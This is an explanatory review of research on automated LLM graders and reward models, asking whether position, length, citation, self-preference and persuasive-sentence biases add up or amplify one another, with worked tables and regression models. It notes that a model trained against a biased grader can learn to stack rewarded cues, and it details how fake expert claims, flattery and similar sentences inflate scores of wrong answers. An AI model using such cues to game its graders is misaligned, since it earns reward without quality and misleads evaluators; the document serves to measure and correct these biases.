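# Do the biases of automated graders add up or interact?

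## Grader biases and what it means for them to add or interact

Automated graders are models that evaluate text. Developers use them in place of slow, expensive human raters to compare chatbots, rank systems on leaderboards and supply the reward signal for training new language models. Most graders today are large language models or are built from one, and their grades depend partly on features unrelated to the text's quality. A padded answer can score higher than a concise one with the same content, and an answer can win a comparison because it came first in the prompt. A cue is a feature of this kind, and a bias is the systematic change in grade that a cue causes when quality stays the same.

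Researchers have catalogued more than a dozen of these biases, nearly always one at a time, but ordinary answers contain several cues at once. For example, a long reply with a list of references has four if it is also shown first and written by a model from the grader's own family. The effects might add, so that the total shift in the grade is the sum of the separate shifts. They might amplify one another, or they might overlap, so that a further cue adds little once another is present.

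Whether grader biases add or interact matters for both correcting scores and training models. An evaluator who corrects for length and then separately for position relies on the two effects adding. A model trained against a biased grader can learn to produce all the rewarded cues together, and if the cues amplify each other's effects, it would gain more reward than any single-cue test suggests. Very few researchers have argued the question directly. Most positions are implicit in the statistical models and correction methods that researchers chose for other reasons, so attributing a view to those researchers takes some interpretation.

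### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and writes a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did much to establish the practice with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other.

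A reward model usually starts as a language model too, but it gives each answer a single number instead of writing text (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). Developers train it on preference data and then use its scores to train other models.

A grader can mark one answer at a time, called pointwise scoring, or see two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie, called pairwise comparison. Zheng and colleagues noted that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while pointwise marks can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. An LLM judge can use either format. A reward model typically scores each answer separately, and subtracting one score from the other gives a comparison.

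The grading format determines which biases are possible. A grader that reads one answer at a time cannot favour the first or second position. For this reason, Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their audit. Five of the audit's nine kinds of bias involve the order of the answers or refer to an answer by its label.

### Four biases

**Position bias** is a grader's preference for the answer in a particular position in a comparison. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the open model Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged GPT-3.5's answer more detailed and superior when it came first, but chose Vicuna's when the same two answers were swapped.

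**Verbosity bias** is a preference for longer or more elaborate answers, or in some graders for shorter ones, when quality is equal. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original, so that every item was stated twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the longer version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

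**Authority bias** is a change in grade caused by citations, credentials or claims of expert approval that provide no evidence. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the question of whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. The wrong answer cites page 143 of an invented textbook on computational mathematics, and a judge with authority bias gives it more credit because of the citation.

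**Self-preference** is a grader's tendency to overrate text that it or its model family wrote. It is the hardest of the four biases to measure, because a strong model may rank its own answers first when they are in fact the best. In 2023, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data whether this was a bias.

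Later work tries to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference as how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that naive gaps between a judge's ratings of its own and others' work can mix bias with differences in quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw gap across ten judges ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model, but the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

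Graders' preference for their own answers does not always disappear when answer quality is controlled for. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For every answer, they took the average rank from the seven other models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places closer to first than the others did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). Telling the judges who wrote each answer made the effect slightly smaller, by 0.09 places, so it can hardly depend on being told the author. It more likely comes from shared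 style or shared ideas of what a good answer looks like.

That experiment also shows that the four cues depend on different things. Position depends on the slot, so swapping the answers moves the cue to the other one. Length and citations are properties of the answer, so they stay with it after a swap. Self-preference depends on whether the grader matches the author, so the same answer carries the cue for one grader but not for the seven others.

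This makes self-preference hard to isolate in experiments. A researcher can pad an answer or insert a citation at will, but to remove self-preference they must replace either the grader, which introduces the new grader's length and position biases, or the author, which changes the text. Zheng and colleagues had already run into the second problem, because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

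### How large the single biases are now

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran most of Ye and colleagues' tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). They counted how many verdicts changed after one alteration to the prompt, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. The figures below are changed verdicts per 100, after this subtraction.

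| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Worse answer padded | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Better answer padded | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Fake citation on worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Fake citation on better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |

Position bias, the best known of these biases, has nearly disappeared in these judges. Verbosity bias has reversed. Padding the worse answer has almost no effect, but padding the better answer makes it lose a fair number of comparisons it would otherwise win, as expected if the judges penalize padding.

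The effect of citations looks similar in four of the five 2026 judges, where it is clearly larger on the better answer. If a judge favored citations, adding one to the answer it already preferred would be unlikely to make it switch. But these citations were invented and some were implausible, so marking answers down for them may be partly justified. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real sources could show whether it is.

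Other graders look worse than those in the table above. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested graders on an adversarial set of answer pairs. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the small Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax M2 models. The paper's measure of verbosity bias was 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax M2 models. These rates are not corrected for chance, which may explain part of the difference from the table.

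In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve mostly older judges had an average position bias of +0.14, on a scale from −1 to +1 where positive values favour the first slot. GPT-5 leaned slightly the other way. The study also found self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related author.

The best figures for reward models come from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which reports the share of originally correct judgments that turn wrong once a cue favours the worse answer. Across seven reward models, that share ranged from 12.5% to 38.2% for length and from 3.5% to 12.4% for authority. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an LLM judge given the same test, it was 11.2% for length, 3.1% for authority and 9.6% for position.

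Adding any of these numbers together would be a mistake, because they count different things on different texts. A changed verdict is also a crude unit, since a cue can move a grader a long way towards the other answer without changing its verdict.

### The 2×2 design

To find out whether two biases add, take one answer and two cues, say padding and a fake citation. Each cue can be absent or present, so there are four versions of the answer: plain, padded, cited, and both padded and cited. A grader then scores all four. This is the smallest factorial (or crossed) design, an experiment that tests every combination of the cues. If s stands for the score, the interaction is

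I = s(both) − s(first only) − s(second only) + s(neither).

The formula is easier to read after a small rearrangement:

I = [s(both) − s(first only)] − [s(second only) − s(neither)].

The left bracket is the citation's effect on a padded answer, and the right bracket is its effect on a plain one. If the two are equal, I is zero and the biases add. The citation's main effect is the average of the two brackets, so it can look ordinary even when they differ a lot.

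Here are some invented scores on a ten-point scale. In the first three rows padding alone is worth 0.6 and a citation alone 0.4.

| Case | Neither | Padded only | Cited only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Amplifying | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Overlapping | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| Opposite and adding | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0 |

If the biases add, the citation raises the score by 0.4 whether or not the answer is padded. If they amplify each other, it raises the score by 0.4 on the plain answer and 0.9 on the padded one. If they overlap, it raises the score by 0.4 on the plain answer but only 0.1 on the padded one, perhaps because the grader treats both padding and citations as signs of thoroughness and has already given credit for that.

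When a grader rewards both cues, a positive I means that they amplify each other. When it punishes both, a negative I does. Suppose padding alone lowers the score from 5.0 to 4.6, a citation alone lowers it to 4.7, and the two together lower it to 4.0. Then I is −0.3, the same as in the overlapping row, even though the penalties have amplified each other. This case could well arise in practice, since current judges seem to punish padding and often fake citations too, so I is hard to interpret unless the single effects are reported with it.

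The same arithmetic works for pairwise comparison. There, s can be the log-odds that the answer wins, log(p/(1−p)), where p is its probability of winning, and being shown first counts as another cue. The choice between marks, probabilities and log-odds can create an interaction or hide one.

### Cancelling, interacting and occurring together

In the last row of the table, the grader lowers the score by 0.4 for padding and raises it by 0.4 for a citation, so an answer with both gets the same score as the plain answer. These biases add, because the citation raises the score by 0.4 with or without padding, but people easily mistake the cancellation for an interaction. Someone who tested only the plain answer and the answer with both cues would conclude that the grader is unbiased.

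Biases with opposite signs also occur in practice. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured expanded answers, by +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude favoured the shorter version (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). The same two cues could therefore reinforce each other in one judge and cancel in another without interacting in either.

In a true negative interaction, such as the overlapping row, the presence of one cue shrinks the effect of the other. In practice, removing the padding leaves the citation's effect on the score at 0.4 in the cancelling case but raises it from 0.1 to 0.4 in the overlapping case.

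Correlation, unlike interaction, is a property of the texts. Long answers tend to contain more citations, facts and formatting than short ones. Suppose every long answer in a collection has citations and no short one does. Then two of the four combinations of length and citations are missing. The difference in scores between long and short answers combines the length effect, the citation effect and any interaction, and no amount of such data can separate them.

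Ansari and colleagues found that a doubling of length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, but Lukassen and colleagues found that judges of much the same generation marked padding down. The results probably differ because answers that are naturally longer also contain more, while padding is designed to add nothing new. Mikhailov and colleagues raise the same caveat about their own finding that judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and humans in 60.2%.

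When cues overlap only partly in natural text, researchers can try to separate them with a regression. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers to scientific questions, using 12,249 pairs from one dataset and 169 from another. Its model predicts the log-odds that an answer wins from the differences in length, number of citations, source variety and content, so each coefficient describes one feature with the others held constant. On the larger dataset, one standard deviation more source variety was associated with a win rate 5.2 to 7.5 points higher across the four LLM judges.

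These coefficients describe separate effects and would have the same form whether or not the cues interact. To test for an interaction, Hou and colleagues added a term for length multiplied by source variety. It was significant in one of ten models, the one for the Llama judge on the larger dataset.

That is only mild evidence that the biases add. Half of the ten models are based on the 169 pairs, which would reveal only a large interaction, and two of the ten describe human raters. Variety of sources may also be a real merit in a scientific answer rather than a cue. Hou and colleagues state explicitly that their results are correlations.

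Ansari and colleagues also provide limited evidence on how length and self-preference interact. On the physicians' questions, self-preference was weaker for answers that were longer than usual, by 0.54 places for each doubling. In simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, it was stronger, by 0.24 to 0.33 places. The opposite signs might reflect a real interaction that depends on the task, or equally some other difference between long answers and long consultations, because nobody varied length while holding content fixed.

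### Catalogues with one cue at a time

The large catalogues of grader bias avoid the correlation problem by inserting cues on purpose. CALM, by Ye and colleagues, covers twelve biases. Each test alters one thing in an answer or the instructions and checks whether the verdict changes. JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, also covers twelve, in reward models as well as LLM judges. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests seven, with 500 samples for each.

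All of these studies try to control for cues other than the one being tested. For every bias except length, Zhou and colleagues discarded pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* randomizes the order of the answers so that position does not affect the other tests. This is good practice for measuring one bias, but it discards the information needed to detect an interaction, because averaging over both positions gives the main effect of a citation and hides whether the citation had a larger effect in one position than in the other.

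According to Lukassen and colleagues, CALM's data always list the better answer first, and its examples attach the fake citation to the worse one. The citation therefore always appears in the second position, and its effect in the first position is unknown.

Even the single effects are measured on different texts. CALM tests the effect of padding (verbosity bias) on mathematics and science questions with definite answers, and the effect of citations (authority bias) on a separate set of open-ended requests. Lukassen and colleagues kept that division and, like the others, changed one thing per prompt. These tests therefore include scores for answers with neither padding nor citations and for answers with one of the two, but none for an answer with both.

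## The case that biases add

Without scores for answers that contain both cues, anyone who corrects for several biases at once has to assume how they combine. People usually assume that the biases add, so their statistical model gives each bias its own term and sums the terms. To correct for one bias, they set its term to zero and leave the others unchanged.

Few people defend outright the assumption that biases add, but there is a decent argument for it. If the effects of ten cues add, a model needs only ten numbers to describe them, while a model with interactions may need up to 45 more, one for each pair. A sum also reproduces quite a lot of behaviour that at first looks like an interaction. So it seems fair to ask anyone who thinks biases interact to show where the sum is wrong.

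### One term for each bias

The clearest version of the model comes from Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. They extend the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a score and the log-odds that one answer beats another is the difference between the two scores. With the biases included, the log-odds that a judge picks answer a, shown first, over answer b is

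θ(a) − θ(b) + Σₘ cₘ[xₘ(a) − xₘ(b)] + κ.

Here θ is an answer's quality, and xₘ is the amount of cue m, such as length, in the answer. cₘ is the judge's response to one unit of that cue. The last term, κ, is the advantage of being shown first, and it is negative if the judge favours the second position. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of winning, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%.

No term multiplies one cue by another, so the interaction is zero by assumption. According to Xu and colleagues, self-preference would fit in the same way as length or formatting, with another variable x for whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family and a coefficient for that variable.

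### Length control and style control

Two well-known corrections from 2024 have the same form. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark was easy to game. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

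To fix this, they predicted the judge's verdicts by adding three terms in log-odds: which model wrote the answer, how much longer the answer was than the baseline's, and the instruction's difficulty. They then removed the length term and recalculated the win rates. The range of the baseline's win rates narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

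Dubois and colleagues also give a reason why an additive model is natural here. Swapping the two answers must flip the sign of the log-odds, and any term based on a single difference between the answers flips with it. The obvious interaction term, the difference in length times the difference in citations, stays the same because both factors change sign. To include an interaction, one has to multiply the cues within each answer first and then take the difference between the answers.

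Their model is not purely additive, because it estimates the effect of length separately for each evaluated model, so the same extra length can help one model more than another. If a judge rewarded length more in answers from its own family, these separate slopes would absorb the interaction unnoticed. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also uses multiplication. It multiplies the quality gap by a factor for each judge, so a sensitive judge turns a small gap into a decisive preference. But it has no bias terms, so it doesn't test whether two biases multiply.

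The other correction is for Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correction uses the same method, but its estimates describe human voters, not automated graders. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added "extra, additive style coefficients" to the Bradley–Terry model, one for length and three for markdown formatting (headers, bold text and lists).

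The length coefficient was 0.267 on its own and 0.249 with the formatting terms included. The list coefficient fell much further, from 0.111 to 0.031, when length was added to the model. Length and lists are correlated, so without a length term the list coefficient includes part of the effect of length.

The rankings show how easily this can pass for an interaction. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th place when LMSYS controlled for length, also to 15th when it controlled for formatting, and only to 18th when it controlled for both. Someone who saw just the ranks might conclude that the two biases overlap. But the model contains no interaction, and the likeliest reason for the shortfall is that the two cues tend to occur in the same answers. (Ranks are also a coarse unit, since the gaps between neighbouring models vary.)

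LMSYS called the analysis observational. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the length term would then remove some credit for quality.

The AlpacaEval figures are from 2024 and its judge is long out of date, but the approach has spread. Chatbot Arena is now a company called Arena, and it still ranks models this way. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind its leaderboards, consists of the Bradley–Terry model and an extension for extra features. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. It has also tried "sentiment control", which adds an answer's emoji count and emotional tone to the controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also uses a Bradley–Terry model and controls for length, formatting and loading time.

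When Arena finds a new bias, it adds another term to its ranking model. In March 2026 it began converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. The votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports in May 2026 that the ranking model now has a separate term for each bias. The changelog does not mention a combined term, which would show whether the left-hand advantage is larger for a model from that same organisation.

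This looks like a choice of convenience more than a finding. Arena's *FAQ* gives the ease of adding features as one reason for using Bradley–Terry. In August 2025, Arena made the model without style terms the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. The effect of a cue therefore depended on the task, which a single set of fixed coefficients cannot capture. This is a kind of interaction, but it is between a cue and a task rather than between two cues, so an additive model can handle it by estimating separate coefficients for each task.

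### Stacking and cancelling without an interaction

Xu and colleagues fitted their model to 15 LLM judges, and their coefficients show how much a plain sum can explain. The judges compared short texts about the Moon. Each text had six statements from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half of the texts, every statement came with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no information. This elaboration is the only cue x in the fitted model. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so a pool of 30 texts gives 870 comparisons.

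The table shows how often each of four judges would choose an elaborated text over a plain one of equal quality, calculated from that judge's coefficients. The percentages are the model's predictions, not observed verdicts.

| Judge | Elaboration (c) | First slot (κ) | Elaborated text first | Elaborated text second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | +1.45 | +1.08 | 93% | 59% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | +1.32 | −1.30 | 50% | 93% |
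| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 | −2.40 | 20% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 87% | 28% |

For Qwen, an elaborated text in the first slot has log-odds of 1.45 + 1.08 = 2.53, or a 93% chance of winning. In the second slot, the position term changes sign, so the log-odds are 1.45 − 1.08 = 0.37, or a 59% chance. Gemini is biased toward the second slot, so its two biases cancel almost exactly when the elaborated text comes first and add when it comes second.

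Now imagine an evaluator who always puts the elaborated text first. They would find a strong taste for elaboration in Qwen, none in Gemini and a clear dislike in DeepSeek-chat, although all three judges have positive elaboration coefficients of roughly similar size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would seem to like elaboration in one slot and dislike it in the other. It would be natural to describe all this as position changing the effect of elaboration, yet in log-odds the effect of elaboration is the same in both slots for every judge. (In percentage points it is not, because of the way log-odds convert to probabilities.)

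Answer quality is a term in the same sum, which may help explain why position bias looks so small in some tests of recent judges. Claude Opus 4.8 has a fitted position coefficient of +1.36, though from only one pool of texts. With that coefficient, the answer in the first slot would win about 80% of the time when both answers are equally good. But an answer that is better by 4 units of log-odds would still win about 93% of the time from the second slot. A test with clearly better and worse answers could therefore miss most of a bias this size. In one such test, by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed only 1 to 6 verdicts in 100.

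Summing the biases also helped identify the best texts. For the five judges that Xu and colleagues class as biased but competent, scoring the texts by wins alone recovered 50% to 80% of the five best. Including the bias terms raised this by 20 to 32 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen, the only two of the five judges with enough pools for a meaningful test.

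This is weaker support for addition than it might seem. A model can improve a ranking while being only roughly right, and a simple after-the-fact adjustment for length did just as well. Nobody compared the fit with that of a model containing an interaction. Also, an authoritative-sounding clause makes a text both longer and more authoritative, so if verbosity and authority bias amplified each other, the single elaboration coefficient would include the extra effect and the model would still look additive.

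Results for GPT-4o-mini give some reason to doubt that biases add. Its coefficients (+0.98 for elaboration and −0.84 for the first slot) predict that it picks the elaborated text 53% of the time when it comes first and 86% when it comes second, or about 70% overall. When Xu and colleagues tested it separately on pairs with equal content, it picked the elaborated text every time. The statistical fit pulls all coefficients towards zero, which may account for much of the gap. Elaboration may also count for more when nothing else separates the two answers, which would be a real interaction between a cue and quality. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

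In the same tests, GPT-4o-mini penalized obvious filler, which fits Lukassen and colleagues' finding that recent judges mark padding down. Length is therefore not a single cue with a single coefficient, even for one judge.

### Self-preference as one more term

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat self-preference the same way in *Beyond the Surface*. They model a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus a bias, and put the difference between two such scores into a Bradley–Terry model. They estimate quality from the combined verdicts of three other LLMs. To keep other biases out, they average over both orders of the answers and limit the answers' length. These controls isolate self-preference if the biases add. But if self-preference were stronger in long answers, limiting length would change the amount of self-preference they measured.

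The most direct attempt to put length and self-preference in one model is by Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then rated all the answers, including their own. Three people also rated each answer, on the same six dimensions, such as completeness and helpfulness. The regression is

judge's rating = a + b × human rating + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if another model in its family did) + error,

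with further adjustments for how lenient each judge is and for the dimension. The self-preference term γ was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative for Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families. The effects were around 0.02 in size, on a scale where average ratings mostly fell between 0.90 and 1, but differences of that size can decide which of two strong models ranks higher.

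Verbosity bias could have produced these self-preference estimates, because a judge that likes long answers and writes long answers will seem to favour its own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked this by adding a term for length, estimated separately for each judge, and found the estimates "virtually unchanged". The judges did rate longer answers higher, but this association almost disappeared once the statistical model included the human ratings.

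So length does not explain self-preference in their data, at least not as a confounder. If it did, adding the length term should have changed γ. But the two biases could still interact without changing γ. Suppose, to invent an example, that a judge overrates its own long answers by 0.04 and its own short ones not at all, and that half of every model's answers are long. Without a length term, γ is 0.02, the average of 0.04 and 0. Adding the term leaves γ at 0.02, because the judge's own answers are long as often as other models' answers are. The length term would be close to zero, since only one answer in nine is the judge's own.

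Self-preference in this example depends entirely on length, yet the check gives the same result that Spiliopoulou and colleagues report. They would have needed a term for length multiplied by authorship to detect such a dependence, and they did not fit one. Ansari and colleagues let self-preference vary with length and found that it did, but in opposite directions on their two tasks.

Controlling for length also leaves the effects of other stylistic features in the self-preference term. Chen and colleagues had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the answers of both competing models in the same style. Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference, measured as its excess win rate for its own answers, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Part of the self-preference term apparently reflects a preference for certain features of the text, so the terms in the sum may not correspond to separate biases.

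### What comparisons cannot separate

All of these corrections need to tell bias from quality, and Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot do this for a cue that belongs to the answer. Take any number δ, add δx to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from the coefficient c. The log-odds become

[θ(a) + δx(a)] − [θ(b) + δx(b)] + (c − δ)[x(a) − x(b)] + κ = θ(a) − θ(b) + c[x(a) − x(b)] + κ.

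A judge that favors elaboration, reading texts of equal quality, has the same predicted verdicts as a fair judge reading texts that elaboration has improved, so the verdicts can't distinguish the two. Position bias avoids this problem because the same two answers can appear in both orders, which separates the position effect, κ, from the quality of the answers.

More data does not help to estimate c. Xu and colleagues tested four judges on pools of four sizes, with three pools of each size, for a total of 48 combinations of judge and pool. In each one they changed c by up to 1 in either direction, re-estimated the qualities and measured how much worse the model fitted the verdicts. The loss of fit was 0.0000 nats (the unit of log-likelihood) in all 48, even though the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

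The fitting procedure still produces a value for c, but the prior (the starting assumption about plausible values) determines it. The prior treats quality as unrelated to the cue, so any part of an answer's apparent quality that varies with elaboration counts as bias. This is reasonable for the Moon texts, because Xu and colleagues assigned elaboration almost independently of quality. The coefficients in the table above can therefore be used to compare judges on those texts, but they are not general constants of the judges.

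The assumption can be badly wrong on other data. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs with human verdicts, and in some of its subsets the worse answer is deliberately made to look attractive. In one of these, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while the human verdict favoured it 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 86%. The correction made almost no difference on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, where the judge and the humans favoured longer answers about equally often.

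In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people rated longer summaries higher, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries recovered from 52% to 43%. In Nectar, which ranks seven answers to each prompt, the share fell less, from 58% to 52%. The comparison with LLMBar, where the correction helped, is imperfect because only the LLMBar correction used the human verdicts. Still, it makes sense that subtracting a length effect helps when length is irrelevant and does damage when longer answers are better. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the cue passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

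The remedy is to write the same content in two versions, one plain and one elaborated, and give both the same θ. When a judge compares them, quality cancels and the log-odds reduce to c plus or minus κ, depending on the order. With this paired design, the same kind of test gave 10.8 nats of evidence about c in the smallest pools and 172.7 in the largest, so the data now determine the coefficient. The design assumes that the rewriting leaves quality unchanged. That is plausible for an empty clause or a formatting change, but much harder to arrange for self-preference, for the reason Zheng and colleagues gave.

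When paired versions are not available, Xu and colleagues suggest collecting a few trusted verdicts and applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted verdicts, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials. But even with 40, the correction passed in only 59% of the cases where the cue really was irrelevant.

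Style control and length-controlled AlpacaEval avoid the exact form of the problem because they estimate one quality score per model, not one per answer. Each model writes answers of many lengths, so the regression can estimate the effect of length separately from the model's quality. But it must assume that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, apart from whatever the other terms capture. Dubois and colleagues noticed that a developer could exploit this assumption by cutting answers short wherever the model was doing badly, since the regression would then attribute the losses to length. They limited the size of the length term to prevent this.

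This removes much of the evidence that biases add, but it doesn't show that they interact, because the proof assumes the additive model. If two cues both belong to the answer, their product is also a feature of the answer, so the quality term can absorb their interaction just as it absorbs a single bias. An additive model with a quality score for every answer will therefore fit equally well whether or not padding and citations amplify each other, unless the judge also evaluates the same content with and without each cue.

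## The case that biases amplify one another

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that biases amplify one another. It reports scores for all four combinations of two cues, which makes it possible to test an additive model.

### Pairs of cues in wrong mathematics solutions

Hwang and colleagues took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a solution with deliberate errors in the arithmetic, logic or notation, and people checked that they could still follow the reasoning. Fourteen LLM judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

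The cues were seven kinds of persuasive sentence added to a solution. The authority cue is a claim that an expert has checked the work, the majority cue is a claim that most people agree with it, and the consistency cue is a claim that the judge has approved similar work before. The identity cue is an appeal to the judge's role as a logical model, and the reciprocity cue is a request for credit in return for effort. The other two are flattery and pity. None of the seven cues makes a wrong solution more correct, so none should raise the score a fair judge gives it.

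Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model from 2024, gave the solutions an average score of 3.51 without any cue, and no single cue raised that average by more than 0.08. Hwang and colleagues then tried all 21 pairs of cues on this judge and reported the ten with the strongest effect. They did not calculate interactions, but these can be calculated from the published scores. The figures for authority and consistency are below, where I is the interaction.

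| Benchmark | Neither | Authority | Consistency | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.57 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 3.83 | +0.14 |
| MathQA | 3.64 | 3.69 | 3.76 | 3.90 | +0.09 |
| MMLU | 3.70 | 3.76 | 3.80 | 3.90 | +0.04 |
| AMC | 3.53 | 3.55 | 3.59 | 3.78 | +0.17 |
| GSM8K | 3.61 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.82 | +0.05 |
| SVAMP | 3.02 | 3.03 | 3.10 | 3.31 | +0.20 |

On MATH, for instance, I is 3.83 − 3.63 − 3.63 + 3.57 = 0.14. Rounding in the published scores could shift any row by up to 0.02. Averaged over the six benchmarks, authority alone adds 0.05 to the score and consistency alone adds 0.08, but together they add about 0.25. The interaction is therefore about +0.12, and the sum of the two separate effects is only about half of the real increase.

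The other nine pairs go the same way, though not all by as much. The last column below comes from the averages before rounding.

| Pair | Sum of separate effects | Effect together | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency and identity | 0.14 | 0.27 | +0.13 |
| Authority and consistency | 0.13 | 0.25 | +0.12 |
| Majority and consistency | 0.13 | 0.24 | +0.11 |
| Majority and identity | 0.10 | 0.23 | +0.13 |
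| Authority and majority | 0.10 | 0.22 | +0.13 |
| Majority and reciprocity | 0.12 | 0.22 | +0.10 |
| Authority and identity | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Reciprocity and identity | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| Reciprocity and consistency | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| Flattery and consistency | 0.12 | 0.19 | +0.07 |

Ten pairs on six benchmarks make 60 separate interactions. Of these, 59 are positive and one (reciprocity and consistency on MMLU) is zero.

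Hwang and colleagues describe the result as "more than a threefold increase in the bias effect", which makes the amplification sound larger than it is. They compare a pair of cues with a single cue, and a pair would have a stronger effect even if the cues only added. Two equally strong cues that add have twice the effect of one, so only an increase beyond about twofold would indicate amplification. For the top pair, consistency alone adds 0.08 and consistency with identity adds 0.27, more than three times as much. But identity alone adds 0.05, so a plain sum predicts 0.14, and the pair has twice that effect. Over all ten pairs, the joint effect is between 1.3 and 2.3 times the sum.

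### One judge and the ten strongest pairs

Choosing pairs by their joint effect favours pairs that amplify. The eleven unreported pairs are the six that include pity, four more that include flattery, and authority with reciprocity. Their joint effects can be no more than about 0.19, the joint effect of the tenth-ranked pair. The separate effects of authority and reciprocity sum to 0.12, so their interaction can't be much above +0.07. The other ten pairs have smaller separate effects, which leaves more room for amplification (up to about +0.13 for flattery with pity). But any of the eleven interactions could be negative, so about half of all pairs may amplify while the rest overlap, which would make the average interaction much smaller than the table suggests.

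Chance is a less convincing explanation for the ten reported pairs, because the six benchmarks consist of different questions and it would be quite a coincidence if nearly all the errors were in the same direction on all six. Still, Hwang and colleagues give no standard errors for these pairs, and AMC supplied only 40 questions. The 60 interactions also aren't independent, because every pair on a benchmark uses the same no-cue score and most share a single-cue score with several others. If the consistency score on MATH happened to come out low, every pair that includes consistency would seem to amplify on that benchmark.

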